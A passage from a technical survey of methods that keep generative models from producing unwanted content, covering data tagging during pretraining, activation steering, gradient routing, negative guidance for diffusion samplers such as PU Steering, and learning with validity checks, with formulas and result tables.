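Tagging is meant to preserve this ability. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in the training corpus, then put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each one. To generate text, they started with the "good" tag. With a small, 124-million-parameter model, the average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Among the methods they tested, which included filtering and unlikelihood training, tagging offered the best trade-off between low toxicity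 and general ability.

This is conditional generation, which reproduces the contamination if the label means only "unmarked". It works here because a classifier has examined every sentence tagged "good". If 20% of the sentences in the corpus are unwanted and the classifier catches 90% of them with no false positives, 2.4% of the sentences tagged "good" are unwanted, and a model that fits the data perfectly will generate them at that rate. Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to tag the corpus and to score the output, so their toxicity score cannot detect the sentences that the classifier misses.

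In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. They scored the web text for harm with two classifiers and used the higher score, so that fewer harmful passages would be missed. In flagged passages, they inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions. During generation, the model computes the probability that the warning tag would come next after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and keeps the most probable continuation from the rest.

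They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% with raw web text and 43.8% with only the safest text. Adding harmful passages rewritten with explanatory context lowered it to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Adding the tags and the tag-based search lowered it by another 11.6 points, to 8.4%. Most of the rest of the reduction came from the rewritten and synthetic text.

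Maini and colleagues also report a rate of about 30% when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning, and conclude that tagging must begin in pretraining. But the model in that comparison had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so the timing of the tags may explain only part of the difference. A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), tests timing more cleanly by starting the whole set of measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only safe text before that point. Tag-based search worked best when the measures started at 0%. With ordinary sampling and no training after pretraining, models were safest when the measures started at 20% or 60%, and least safe when they had seen only safe text.

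In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) separated dangerous biology from ordinary biology with a tag, a special token they put before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent. Users never get the token. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model. The hazardous questions are multiple-choice, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. RMU is an unlearning method that alters the model's internal representation of hazardous text.

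| | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on general knowledge and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Tags plus refusals | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Negative preference optimization does badly here, unlike on invented authors. Hazardous and harmless biology share most of their vocabulary and facts, so suppressing one damages the other. When the models had to write out their answers, the model trained with this method answered 97.5% of hazardous questions incorrectly, but 16.9% of its answers still contained usable hazardous details, compared with 6.9% for the tagged model. The tagged model also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions.

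Lee and colleagues scored each sentence with a keyword-based measure of hazard and looked for the best cutoff by experiment. They got the best balance on multiple-choice questions by marking 40.5% of the sentences in a collection of hazardous biology papers. Marking fewer left more hazardous knowledge accessible, and marking more reduced accuracy on virology. They did not correct for hazardous sentences below the cutoff. The method also keeps all the hazardous knowledge in the model, so it offers no protection against someone who has the weights and can supply the token.

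### Unwanted text that nobody marked

None of these methods estimates what share of the ordinary corpus is unwanted or subtracts the unmarked unwanted text. Estimating that share is possible with text, as the radiology-report model mentioned earlier does it. Most of the methods rely on a classifier or a keyword score and treat any unwanted text it misses as wanted. Two other studies deal with unmarked text more directly, though neither estimates the share.

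In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately left toxic text unmarked. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then found directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to toxicity, and steered the models by shifting the activity away from those directions during generation. They hypothesized that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering disturbs less of everything else. In the table, toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and the last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

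| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With steering, it made the model much less toxic on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, but only slightly less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. There, the 4chan model with weak steering was as toxic as the clean model with medium steering and had a somewhat lower loss, but at a loss of almost 2.9 the clean model was slightly less toxic. On ToxiGen, the steered model's toxicity rose again when the 4chan share exceeded 10%.

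Weak steering of the 4chan model also beat two tagging methods. The better tagging method scored 18.99 on ToxiGen and 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. Both methods label existing text and do not add toxic text, so this comparison is weak evidence of how tags would perform on the 4chan mixture. Steering needs no labels on the training corpus, but finding the directions requires separate examples of toxic and harmless text.

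Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, come closest to the negative-unlabeled problem. They reserve a small part of the network for unwanted knowledge and delete that part after training. They update only the reserved part on text marked as unwanted, and the whole network on unlabeled text. On text known to be wanted, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest learns to work without it.

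An unmarked unwanted passage could therefore change the whole network, but measurements of the training updates showed that such passages mostly changed the reserved part. A plausible explanation is that the reserved part already handles this kind of text, so training continues to refine that part.

In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted language, and left varying shares of the Spanish stories unmarked. Filtering quickly became less effective once it missed even a few Spanish stories. Their method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering at every nonzero share, but its loss on English was somewhat higher. In models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as size increased, but these are very small models by current standards.

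A second test used labels from a real, imperfect classifier to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss on other subjects, the method removed more biology than filtering. It needed about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge. The removal was also hard to reverse. Retraining the model on biology took 92 million tokens to restore its original performance, about as many as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU.

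The method still needs labeled wanted text, which in the story experiment was a quarter of the English. It also has no defined target distribution. If a passage could belong to either class, as the wound picture could, what the model retains of it after the deletion depends on which part of the network happened to learn it.

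## Negative guidance: steering a trained diffusion model while it samples

Negative guidance changes how a trained diffusion model samples without changing the model itself. At every denoising step, the sampler pushes the image away from the unwanted condition, so a user can choose what to avoid after training and choose differently for the next image. The exact formula for how hard to push includes the unwanted posterior, which is unknown during sampling, and the methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it.

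### The exact correction

A diffusion model does not compute the probability of an image, but its noise predictor supplies the gradient of the log density, called the score:

$$s_t(x)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)=-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of training images after $t$ steps of noise, and the second equality holds for a perfectly trained predictor. The score points in the direction that increases a noisy image's probability fastest, and sampling follows this direction with some added randomness.

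Write $r_t(x)$ for the unwanted posterior of a noisy image, meaning the probability that the image underneath the noise is unwanted. Noise affects wanted and unwanted images alike, so the formula behind rejection sampling holds at every noise level: the density of noisy wanted images is proportional to $p_t(x)(1-r_t(x))$. Its score is

$$s_t^{\text{wanted}}(x)=s_t(x)+\nabla_x\log(1-r_t(x))=s_t(x)-\frac{r_t(x)}{1-r_t(x)}\,\nabla_x\log r_t(x)$$

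By Bayes' rule, $r_t(x)=\beta\,p_t(x\mid\text{unwanted})/p_t(x)$. The contamination rate $\beta$ is a constant and has no gradient, so $\nabla_x\log r_t$ is the difference between two scores, and

$$s_t^{\text{wanted}}(x)=s_t(x)-\frac{r_t(x)}{1-r_t(x)}\,\big(s_t^{\text{unwanted}}(x)-s_t(x)\big)$$

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) derives this correction. A conditional model with the labels "unlabeled" and "unwanted" supplies both scores. The fraction is the odds that the image is unwanted. At the start of sampling, the image is pure static and gives no information about what it will become, so $r_t=\beta$ and the odds are $\beta/(1-\beta)$, or 0.25 in the gore-site example. As a picture emerges, the odds fall to zero if it is a landscape, settle at 1.25 if it is the wound picture, and grow without limit if it is a torture scene.

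### Sign-flipped guidance and negative prompts

Text-to-image models routinely use the same difference of scores to follow a prompt more closely. This is classifier-free guidance, which adds a multiple of the prompt's score minus the score without a prompt. Reversing the sign pushes the image away from a prompt instead:

$$s_t(x)-\eta\,\big(s_t^{\text{unwanted}}(x)-s_t(x)\big)$$

Sign-flipped guidance therefore replaces the odds with a constant $\eta$. Most users know it as the negative prompt, a second text box for things the picture should not contain. The box exists because text encoders handle negation badly. In an example from Koulischer and colleagues, asking Stable Diffusion for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache" almost guarantees a mustache. The usual implementation replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the negative prompt, and *Training-Free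 Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this as a baseline.

With a constant $\eta$, sign-flipped guidance pushes hardest on images that are already fine. The ordinary score is a weighted average of the unwanted and wanted scores, $s_t=r_t\,s_t^{\text{unwanted}}+(1-r_t)\,s_t^{\text{wanted}}$. Substituting this into both formulas shows that the exact push is $r_t$ times $(s_t^{\text{wanted}}-s_t^{\text{unwanted}})$, whereas the sign-flipped push is $\eta(1-r_t)$ times the same difference.

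Suppose that each image is a single number, that wanted images follow a bell curve around 2 and unwanted ones a bell curve around −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that $\beta=0.2$. Without noise, the pushes to the right are:

| Position | Unwanted posterior | Exact push | Sign-flipped push, $\eta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.999 | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 4.00 |

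An image at 2 is at the center of the wanted data, but sign-flipped guidance still pushes it to the right. The guided score reaches zero only at 6, four standard deviations from that center, and samples gather there.

In terms of densities, sign-flipped guidance targets $p(x)/r(x)^{\eta}$, which is infinite wherever the unwanted posterior $r(x)$ is zero and so may not define a distribution. Koulischer and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from low-dimensional examples, since negative prompts are often useful in practice.

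The timing of the guidance also matters. *VSF* (2025) reports earlier findings that a negative prompt acts with a delay, neutralizing an object after it has begun to appear, and that applying the prompt too early can even induce the object. Waiting until later steps helped. When unwanted images are rare, the exact formula also applies only weak guidance at first. Safe Latent Diffusion, a widely used method for Stable Diffusion, varies the guidance strength from pixel to pixel according to how far apart the two noise predictions are.

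### Dynamic Negative Guidance: a running estimate of the odds

Koulischer and colleagues keep the odds in the formula and estimate $r_t$ while the image develops. At each step, the ordinary model predicts where the image will go next, $\mu_t$, and so does the model of unwanted data, $\mu_t^{\text{unwanted}}$. Once the step is complete, the sampler checks which prediction was closer:

$$\log r_{t-1}=\log r_t-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big(\|x_{t-1}-\mu_t^{\text{unwanted}}\|^2-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_t\|^2\Big)$$

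where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the randomness added at that step. If the new image is closer to the unwanted model's prediction, the estimate rises and so does the push. The first estimate is a guess at $\beta$, so an error in that guess carries over to the target just as it does in subtraction.

In practice the estimate falls more easily than it rises. A model trained only on cats predicts very badly for a truck, while the ordinary model can handle both, so a truck lowers the estimate sharply but a cat raises it only slightly. Koulischer and colleagues compensate by shrinking the difference to about a fifth, adding a small constant that raises the estimate slightly, and clamping the result between a minimum and a maximum. They also choose the initial guess to suit the dataset. After these changes, the estimate is no longer really a posterior. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) explains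 that clamping is necessary because a tiny error in a posterior near 1 changes the odds enormously. For example, moving the posterior from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the odds from 99 to 999.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Koulischer and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on a single class and used it to steer an ordinary model away from that class. When the guidance was strong enough to remove nearly all of the forbidden class, their method balanced the remaining classes better and achieved a better FID than both negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. The model of the forbidden class was trained on all the available images of that class, thousands more than a user with a few marked examples would have.

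They also used Stable Diffusion 2 to generate images such as an English breakfast, with "an egg" as the negative prompt. Both their method and the ordinary negative prompt removed eggs. With an irrelevant negative prompt, such as a view of a skyline, the estimated odds fell to zero and the breakfast stayed almost unchanged, whereas the ordinary negative prompt altered it unnecessarily. They tested only five prompts and did not use a classifier to measure how often the eggs were removed.

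Dynamic Negative Guidance would be exact with perfect scores, infinitely many steps and $\eta=1$. Takagi and Sugiyama measured the effect of the number of steps on a mixture of bell curves with known scores. The leak, which is the average true unwanted posterior of the generated samples, fell from 0.053 with 100 steps to 0.020 with 2,000, while a sampler that used the wanted score directly reached about 0.011. With $\eta$ above 1, the method does not in general sample from the tilted density, contrary to what Koulischer and colleagues write, because tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting. DIRECTOR, the language model with a safety classifier, has a similar problem when its exponent is above 1.

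### When the guidance subtracts too much

If the trainer overestimates $\beta$, the subtraction formula gives negative probabilities, and it is not obvious what a sampler that follows the corresponding score will do. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, answer this for rectified flow, a relative of diffusion models that turns noise into images without adding randomness along the way. They aim at

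$$(1+\alpha)\,\pi^+(x)-\alpha\,\pi^-(x)$$

where $\pi^+$ is a distribution to promote and $\pi^-$ one to suppress. If $\pi^+$ is the unlabeled data, $\pi^-$ the unwanted data and $\alpha=\beta/(1-\beta)$, this is the subtraction formula, and the guidance strength they derive is again the odds $r/(1-r)$.

They prove, under a regularity assumption, that the sampler never enters a region where the difference is negative. It also avoids a buffer around that region, and the probability it loses in the buffer exactly equals the size of the negative probability. Everywhere else it matches the formula. In the four-picture example, assuming $\beta=0.3$ instead of 0.2 gave the torture scene a probability of −0.071. If the pictures were points in a continuous space, the sampler would avoid the torture scene and also lose 0.071 of positive probability next to it, which is more than the 0.043 the formula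 assigns to the wound picture.

Liao and colleagues obtain the odds either from a classifier trained on noisy images or by tracking the ratio of the two densities along each path. On two-dimensional mixtures with known densities, weak constant guidance left samples near the unwanted clusters, and strong constant guidance pushed samples into areas with hardly any wanted data. Guidance with the exact ratio avoided both problems. In a maze-navigation test, the model generated some paths that crossed walls, even though all the training paths were collision-free. Treating points inside the walls as unwanted data removed the crossings and preserved most of the variety of routes. Liao and colleagues also report less nudity from Stable Diffusion 3.5 under prompts designed to provoke it, with little change in how well pictures matched their prompts.

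### The Safe Denoiser: closeness to reference images

All of these methods need a score for the unwanted data, but a user may have only a folder of images, such as copyrighted pictures that no prompt describes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, steer away from such a folder directly. They adjust $\hat x_0$, the model's current estimate of the finished image:

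$$\hat x_{\text{safe}}=\hat x_0+\eta\,K(x_t)\,\big(\hat x_0-m(x_t)\big)$$

$K(x_t)$ is the average probability density of reaching the current noisy image by adding noise to one of the references, so it is large when the image is close to them. $m(x_t)$ is an average of the references, weighted toward the closest ones. The sampler therefore moves the estimate away from nearby references.

The exact version has the same form, with the odds in place of $\eta K$. Written out, the odds are

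$$\frac{r_t(x)}{1-r_t(x)}=\frac{\beta\,p_t(x\mid\text{unwanted})}{(1-\beta)\,p_t(x\mid\text{wanted})}$$

$K$ estimates the unwanted density in the numerator of the exact weight, and the constant $\eta$ replaces everything else, including the wanted density in the denominator. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) explains that the exact weight is impractical to compute because the denominator would require comparing the noisy image with most of the training set at every step.

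Without the denominator, the method can't distinguish an image that appears only in the unwanted data from one that is also common in the wanted data. The wound picture and the torture scene are equally common on the gore site, so in the final steps both have the same $K$, although the exact odds are 1.25 for the wound picture and infinite for the torture scene. Kim and colleagues' theory excludes this case. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which extends the method to text, says the theory assumes that the safe and unsafe training data do not overlap and that the safe set is much larger.

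The Safe Denoiser and its successors usually act during only part of the sampling run to protect image quality. This is a problem for newer generators that need only a few steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that one successor acts during the first 20% of the run, which includes none of the steps in a four-step run. For a fair comparison, the paper had to apply that successor's guidance throughout the run.

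### PU Steering: many samples at once

Takagi and Sugiyama argue that because these methods estimate the odds for an image from that image alone, more computation can't correct the estimate, and $\eta$ doesn't correspond to any particular target. Their own method, PU Steering, aims to sample from the tilted density with avoidance strength $\lambda$. It generates many images, called particles, together and uses the whole group to learn which images are unwanted.

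The particles start as static. Each denoising step then has four parts:

1. **Move.** An existing guidance method, such as the Safe Denoiser, moves every particle one step.
2. **Learn.** A small classifier estimates the unwanted posterior $f_t(x)$ from the positive-unlabeled risk, with reference images as the marked examples and the particles as the unlabeled data.
3. **Reweight.** Each particle receives a new weight according to how well it fits the tilted density.
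4. **Resample.** If a few particles hold too much of the total weight, the sampler draws a new group from the old one, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones.

This combination of moving, weighting and resampling is known as sequential Monte Carlo. The classifier makes it more complicated than usual. It needs unlabeled data that represents the unguided model, but guidance has already moved the particles away from unwanted images. Each particle therefore has two weights, which both depend on the ratio

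$$\rho_t=\frac{\text{probability density of this move under the unguided model}}{\text{probability density of this move under the guidance}}$$

The **background weight** is how much a particle should count for the group to represent what the unguided model would have produced. It starts at 1, and every step multiplies it by $\rho_t$. If guidance made a particle's move twice as likely as it would have been under the unguided model, that step halves the particle's weight. The classifier uses this weight for its unlabeled data.

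The **target weight** says how much a particle should count if the group is to represent the tilted density. Every step multiplies it by

$$\rho_t\cdot\frac{h_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}{h_t(x_t)},\qquad h_t(x)=\big(1-f_t(x)\big)^{\lambda_t}$$

where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 at the start to $\lambda$ at the end. Suppose that $\rho_t=0.5$, that the strength is 1 before and after the step, and that a particle's estimated posterior rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The fraction is $0.4/0.8=0.5$, so the target weight falls to a quarter of its previous value.

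The user can supply a score for the unwanted condition instead of reference images. A third weight, the **unwanted weight**, then makes the same particles represent what the model would produce under that condition, so they can also serve as the marked examples.

The sampler uses the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, computed from the target weights $w$, to determine when to resample. For 128 particles, this is 128 if all weights are equal and 64 if half of the particles have equal weights and the rest have zero weight. After resampling, the sampler resets every target weight to 1. It also divides each copy's background weight by its old target weight, because particles with large target weights now appear more often.

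Over a whole run, the classifier terms cancel between consecutive steps and leave only $(1-f_0(x_0))^{\lambda}$, so errors in the earlier classifiers make the sampler less efficient but do not change its target distribution. With no guidance, $\rho_t$ is always 1, and at $\lambda=1$ the remaining factor is the acceptance probability from rejection sampling. PU Steering can be seen as rejection sampling spread over the whole run, with guidance added so that fewer particles are wasted.

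### What the theorem guarantees

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that, as the numbers of particles and reference images go to infinity, the weighted average over particles of any bounded function of the output converges to that function's average under the tilted density. The tilt applies to the pretrained sampler's own output density, so the result holds without perfect scores or infinitely many steps, but any flaws in the model remain. The proof covers a slightly different algorithm, in which the classifier is trained on a separate group of particles and the guidance is mixed with some unguided sampling to keep the weights bounded.

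One condition is that the family of classifiers contains the true posterior. Otherwise, extra particles only bring the output closer to the wrong target. This condition is hard to satisfy for images, where Takagi and Sugiyama use a linear classifier on a network's internal features or a kernel model on shrunken images. Even on a mixture of Gaussians, their classifier ranked samples almost perfectly near the end of the run, but its gradient pointed in a rather different direction from the true one (cosine similarity of about 0.18).

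The unwanted posterior must also stay away from 0 and 1, because the proof divides by powers of $1-r$. This condition excludes classes that do not overlap, such as most photographs of airplanes and frogs. It even excludes the mixtures of bell curves in the paper's own experiments, because far from the center one curve dominates the others and the posterior approaches 0 or 1. In practice, violating the condition may be harmless. If a classifier assigns the torture scene 0.999 instead of 1, then at $\lambda=1$ the scene makes up about one in 8,000 outputs.

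The experiment on bell curves also breaks the proof's requirement that the contamination rate be correct, and this departure matters more. The true rate was 0.25, but the classifier used a rate that started at 0.15 and fell to about 0.02. Takagi and Sugiyama justify changing the rate by noting that only the final classifier has to be accurate, but the final rate was the least accurate. With unlimited data, that classifier would output about a twelfth of the true posterior, and at $\lambda=1$ the leak would fall only from 0.25 to about 0.23. The measured leak was far lower, so the theorem can't fully explain the result. Perhaps the guided particles leave the unwanted region so early that the classifier gets almost no unlabeled data there and becomes overconfident.

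### Results on bell curves

Each mixture had twelve bell curves in three dimensions, and three of the curves were unwanted. Each method generated 1,024 samples in 100 steps. The table gives the mean leak over 50 random mixtures and the Wasserstein distance from the wanted data, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match that data. The oracle is a diffusion sampler that uses the true score of the wanted data.

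| Method | Leak | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Sign-flipped, $\eta=0.5$ | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Sign-flipped, $\eta=1$ | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, $\eta=1$ | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, $\eta=2$ | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.012 | 1.5 |

PU Steering matches the oracle's leak, and its distance is only slightly worse. The difference in distance is probably real, since it is about three standard errors. Takagi and Sugiyama attribute it to resampling, which leaves too many particles on some curves and too few on others. Dynamic Negative Guidance at $\eta=1$ has a slightly smaller distance than PU Steering but more than four times the leak.

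They describe the failure of sign-flipped guidance as a collapse onto a few wanted curves, but many samples must have landed far outside the data, as in the one-dimensional example. At $\eta=3$ the method's distance reached 102, although the centers of the curves lie only about 10 units from the middle, and half of its samples were not near any wanted curve.

### Results on images

On CIFAR-10, PU Steering used 128 particles, moved by the Safe Denoiser, and 200 reference images per unwanted class. Takagi and Sugiyama replaced the positive-unlabeled loss with ordinary cross-entropy, which treats every particle as wanted. They argue that this becomes reasonable as resampling removes the unwanted particles. They also set $\rho_t$ to 1 in the target weight because the true ratio varied too much for 128 particles. The weights then no longer correct the bias of the guidance, so the particles approach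 a tilted version of the distribution the Safe Denoiser produces. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover this procedure.

It still improved on the Safe Denoiser. With airplanes as the unwanted class, the Safe Denoiser at $\eta=0.3$ produced 4.8% airplanes with an FID of 20.8. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 reduced the rate to 3.0% but more than doubled the FID, to 46.0. Keeping $\eta$ at 0.3 and adding the classifier and resampling gave 3.5% and an FID of 24.7. Avoiding all four kinds of vehicle was harder. The rate fell from 27.6% to 19.9% at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=2$ it was 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 18 points between batches, so some batches evidently went badly wrong.

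The largest test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the prompt "a painting of a cafe terrace at night under a starry sky", which often produces imitations of Van Gogh. Safe Latent Diffusion moved the particles. The avoided-style rate in the table is the average probability that a separate detector assigned to Van Gogh's style, not the share of images in that style.

| Method | Avoided-style rate | FID |
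|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 0.409 | 61.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest published setting | 0.334 | 43.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, amplified further | 0.296 | 43.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, $\eta=200$ | 0.303 | 44.9 |
| Sign-flipped, $\eta=3$ | 0.224 | 82.8 |
| PU Steering, 64 particles | 0.276 | 33.5 |
| PU Steering, 128 particles | 0.235 | 28.1 |
| Filtered images ("floor") | 0.238 | 18.5 |

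The floor is the quarter of the unguided images with the lowest detector scores. PU Steering with 128 particles matches the floor's rate and has by far the best FID of the guidance methods. Sign-flipped guidance has a slightly lower rate, but its images have washed-out colors and distortions. FID compares each method's images with another set selected in the same way as the floor, so avoiding the style also improves FID.

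This experiment used the positive-unlabeled loss but again set $\rho_t$ to 1. It also rescaled the classifier's output so that an average particle always had an estimated posterior of about one half, and limited how much the weights could differ. The value $\lambda=16$ therefore doesn't have its usual meaning. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 and 24 did not reduce the rate, which went from 0.235 to 0.243 and 0.253. The test is good evidence that a classifier and resampling can improve existing guidance, but it covers only one prompt and one style, and it gives little evidence on whether the sampler reaches the density in the theorem.

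### The cost of joint sampling

Halving the number of particles to 64 raised the avoided-style rate to 0.276 and the FID to 33.5. An independent repetition with 64 particles gave almost the same numbers, so the worse results are not due to chance. The method adds only modest computation for someone who wants 128 versions of the same picture, since the classifier is small and reuses predictions that Safe Latent Diffusion already makes. It is wasteful for someone who wants only one. The particles also have to share a prompt and run together, which suits a data center better than a laptop.

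Resampling duplicates some particles, so some of the final images share an ancestor. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, the 128 final particles descended from an average of 56 distinct ancestors. Copies diverge after resampling because each receives fresh noise, but copies made late in the run have little time to do so.

Rejection is the obvious alternative to PU Steering. The floor is a form of rejection that generates four images for each one it keeps, and it has a better FID than PU Steering. It requires a good detector for Van Gogh's style, whereas PU Steering learns its classifier during the run. But a user could generate some images in advance, train a positive-unlabeled classifier on them once, and use it to reject unwanted images. Takagi and Sugiyama did not compare their method with this simpler alternative. Joint sampling should have the advantage when nearly all unguided output is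 unwanted, because rejection then needs many attempts.

### Guidance compared with retraining

When the unwanted data changes, negative guidance needs only a new prompt or a new folder of references, with no retraining. It also avoids the damage retraining can do. *Pristine Models* (2026) argues that unsafe concepts become entangled with useful ones during training, so removing them afterwards harms both. In its test on dog images, the best-balanced existing removal method had an FID of 12.4 on the concepts it was supposed to keep, compared with 8.4 for the paper's own method.

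Guidance, like rejection, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply guidance to every request, but once the weights are public, anyone can use an ordinary sampler and get the unwanted images at their original rate. Takagi and Sugiyama note that their method could be reversed to amplify the unwanted condition, though they add that the pretrained model and existing guidance already make this possible. For a public model, only filtering the training data or retraining offers any protection.

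*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that prompt-based guidance does not combine well with retraining a model to unlearn a concept. The guidance works only if the model links the negative prompt to the unwanted images, and a retrained model may no longer make that link even if it can still produce the images. The paper restores the effect by replacing the prompt with an embedding (a numerical stand-in for text) extracted from harmful images. This requires a collection of such images and a separate extraction for each retrained model, although some embeddings showed signs of working on other models too. Guidance from reference images might avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on linking a word to images.

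## Validity feedback: guarantees when the generator's own outputs can be checked

The convergence theorems for PuriGAN and PU Steering assume unlimited data or unlimited particles, so they give no guarantees for finite amounts. Such guarantees are possible if the trainer can check whether the generator's own outputs are acceptable. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, worked out how many checks are enough.

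Even if every training example is acceptable, a model that is too simple for the data will produce things the data never contained. Suppose a model draws points uniformly from a rectangle, and the acceptable points form an L that fills three quarters of a square, with the data spread evenly over the L. The rectangle that makes the data most probable has to contain every training example, so it is the whole square, and 25% of the model's output falls in the empty quarter. A rectangle that covers half of the square and stays inside the L avoids this but misses a third of the data.

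Hanneke and colleagues call an item valid if a checker accepts it and invalid otherwise. An invalid item is unwanted in the sense used so far, but it need not resemble anything in the training data. For example, a model that picks each word based on the previous two writes mostly nonsense after training on the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Valid generative modeling

The learner can draw samples from the data distribution $p$, which for now contains only valid items. It can also query an invalidity oracle, a procedure that returns $\mathrm{Inv}(x)=1$ if $x$ is invalid and 0 if it is valid. A LaTeX compiler could serve as the oracle for mathematical formulas, but a person would have to do so for ordinary prose.

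The learner also has a family $Q$ of candidate models. For each model $q$, $\mathrm{Inv}(q)$ is the unwanted rate, and the loss measures how poorly the model covers the data:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[L(q(x))\big],\qquad\text{for example}\quad L(q(x))=\min\big(M,\;\log\tfrac{1}{q(x)}\big)$$

The function $L$ decreases as $q(x)$ grows and always lies between 0 and $M$. Without the cap $M$, a model that gave even one data item zero probability would have an infinite loss, which would rule out the half-square rectangle. The cap also makes it possible to estimate the loss reliably from a sample.

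Let $q^*$ be the model with the lowest loss among the members of $Q$ that never produce anything invalid. The learner has to output a distribution $\hat q$ with

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\hat q)\le\mathrm{Loss}(q^*)+\varepsilon_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{Inv}(\hat q)\le\varepsilon_2$$

Hanneke and colleagues call this task valid generative modeling. The guarantee is only relative to the best valid model in $Q$, so if the best valid rectangle misses a third of the data, the learner may miss a third as well.

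A proper learner must choose $\hat q$ from $Q$, while an improper learner may output any distribution. In ordinary machine learning, this distinction often affects only computing time, but here it determines whether the task is feasible.

### Why a proper learner can fail

Suppose the data consists entirely of the number 0. Each model $q_i$ in the family outputs 0 half the time and some other number $i$ the rest of the time. All these other numbers are invalid except one, $i^*$.

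Every model covers the data equally well, but only $q_{i^*}$ is valid. The samples are all 0 and contain no information about $i^*$, so a proper learner has to query numbers one at a time. With a trillion candidates, this takes half a trillion queries on average. An improper learner can output 0 every time, which is always valid and covers the data perfectly.

The same difficulty arises in a more natural family, the uniform distributions over boxes ($d$-dimensional rectangles). In the proof, each item is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, and the training data is the $d$ lists with a single 1. Validity depends on a secret set of $d/3$ positions. A list is valid if it has fewer than $d/6$ ones, or if all its ones are in secret positions. In the best valid box, the secret positions vary freely and all others are fixed at 0, so a proper learner must find the secret set exactly to match it.

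Again, the training data contains no information about the secret. Queries about lists with fewer than $d/6$ or more than $d/3$ ones are useless because the answer is always the same. For lists in between, one can choose exponentially many possible secret sets that overlap so little that each query rules out at most one. Hanneke and colleagues conclude that a proper learner needs $2^{\Omega(d)}$ queries, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to $d$. This holds even if the learner may output invalid items a quarter of the time, provided its loss must be within $1/(2d)$ of the best.

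The exponent in the proof is small, so the lower bound on queries is weak unless $d$ is large. With $d=784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the proof rules out success only with fewer than about 20 queries, which is too few to matter. With $d=10{,}000$, the bound exceeds $10^{19}$ queries. In two or three dimensions, a proper learner can succeed by trying every box that has a training example on each side.

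### The improper algorithm

The improper learner draws a set of training examples, starts with an empty set of forbidden items, and then repeats the following steps:

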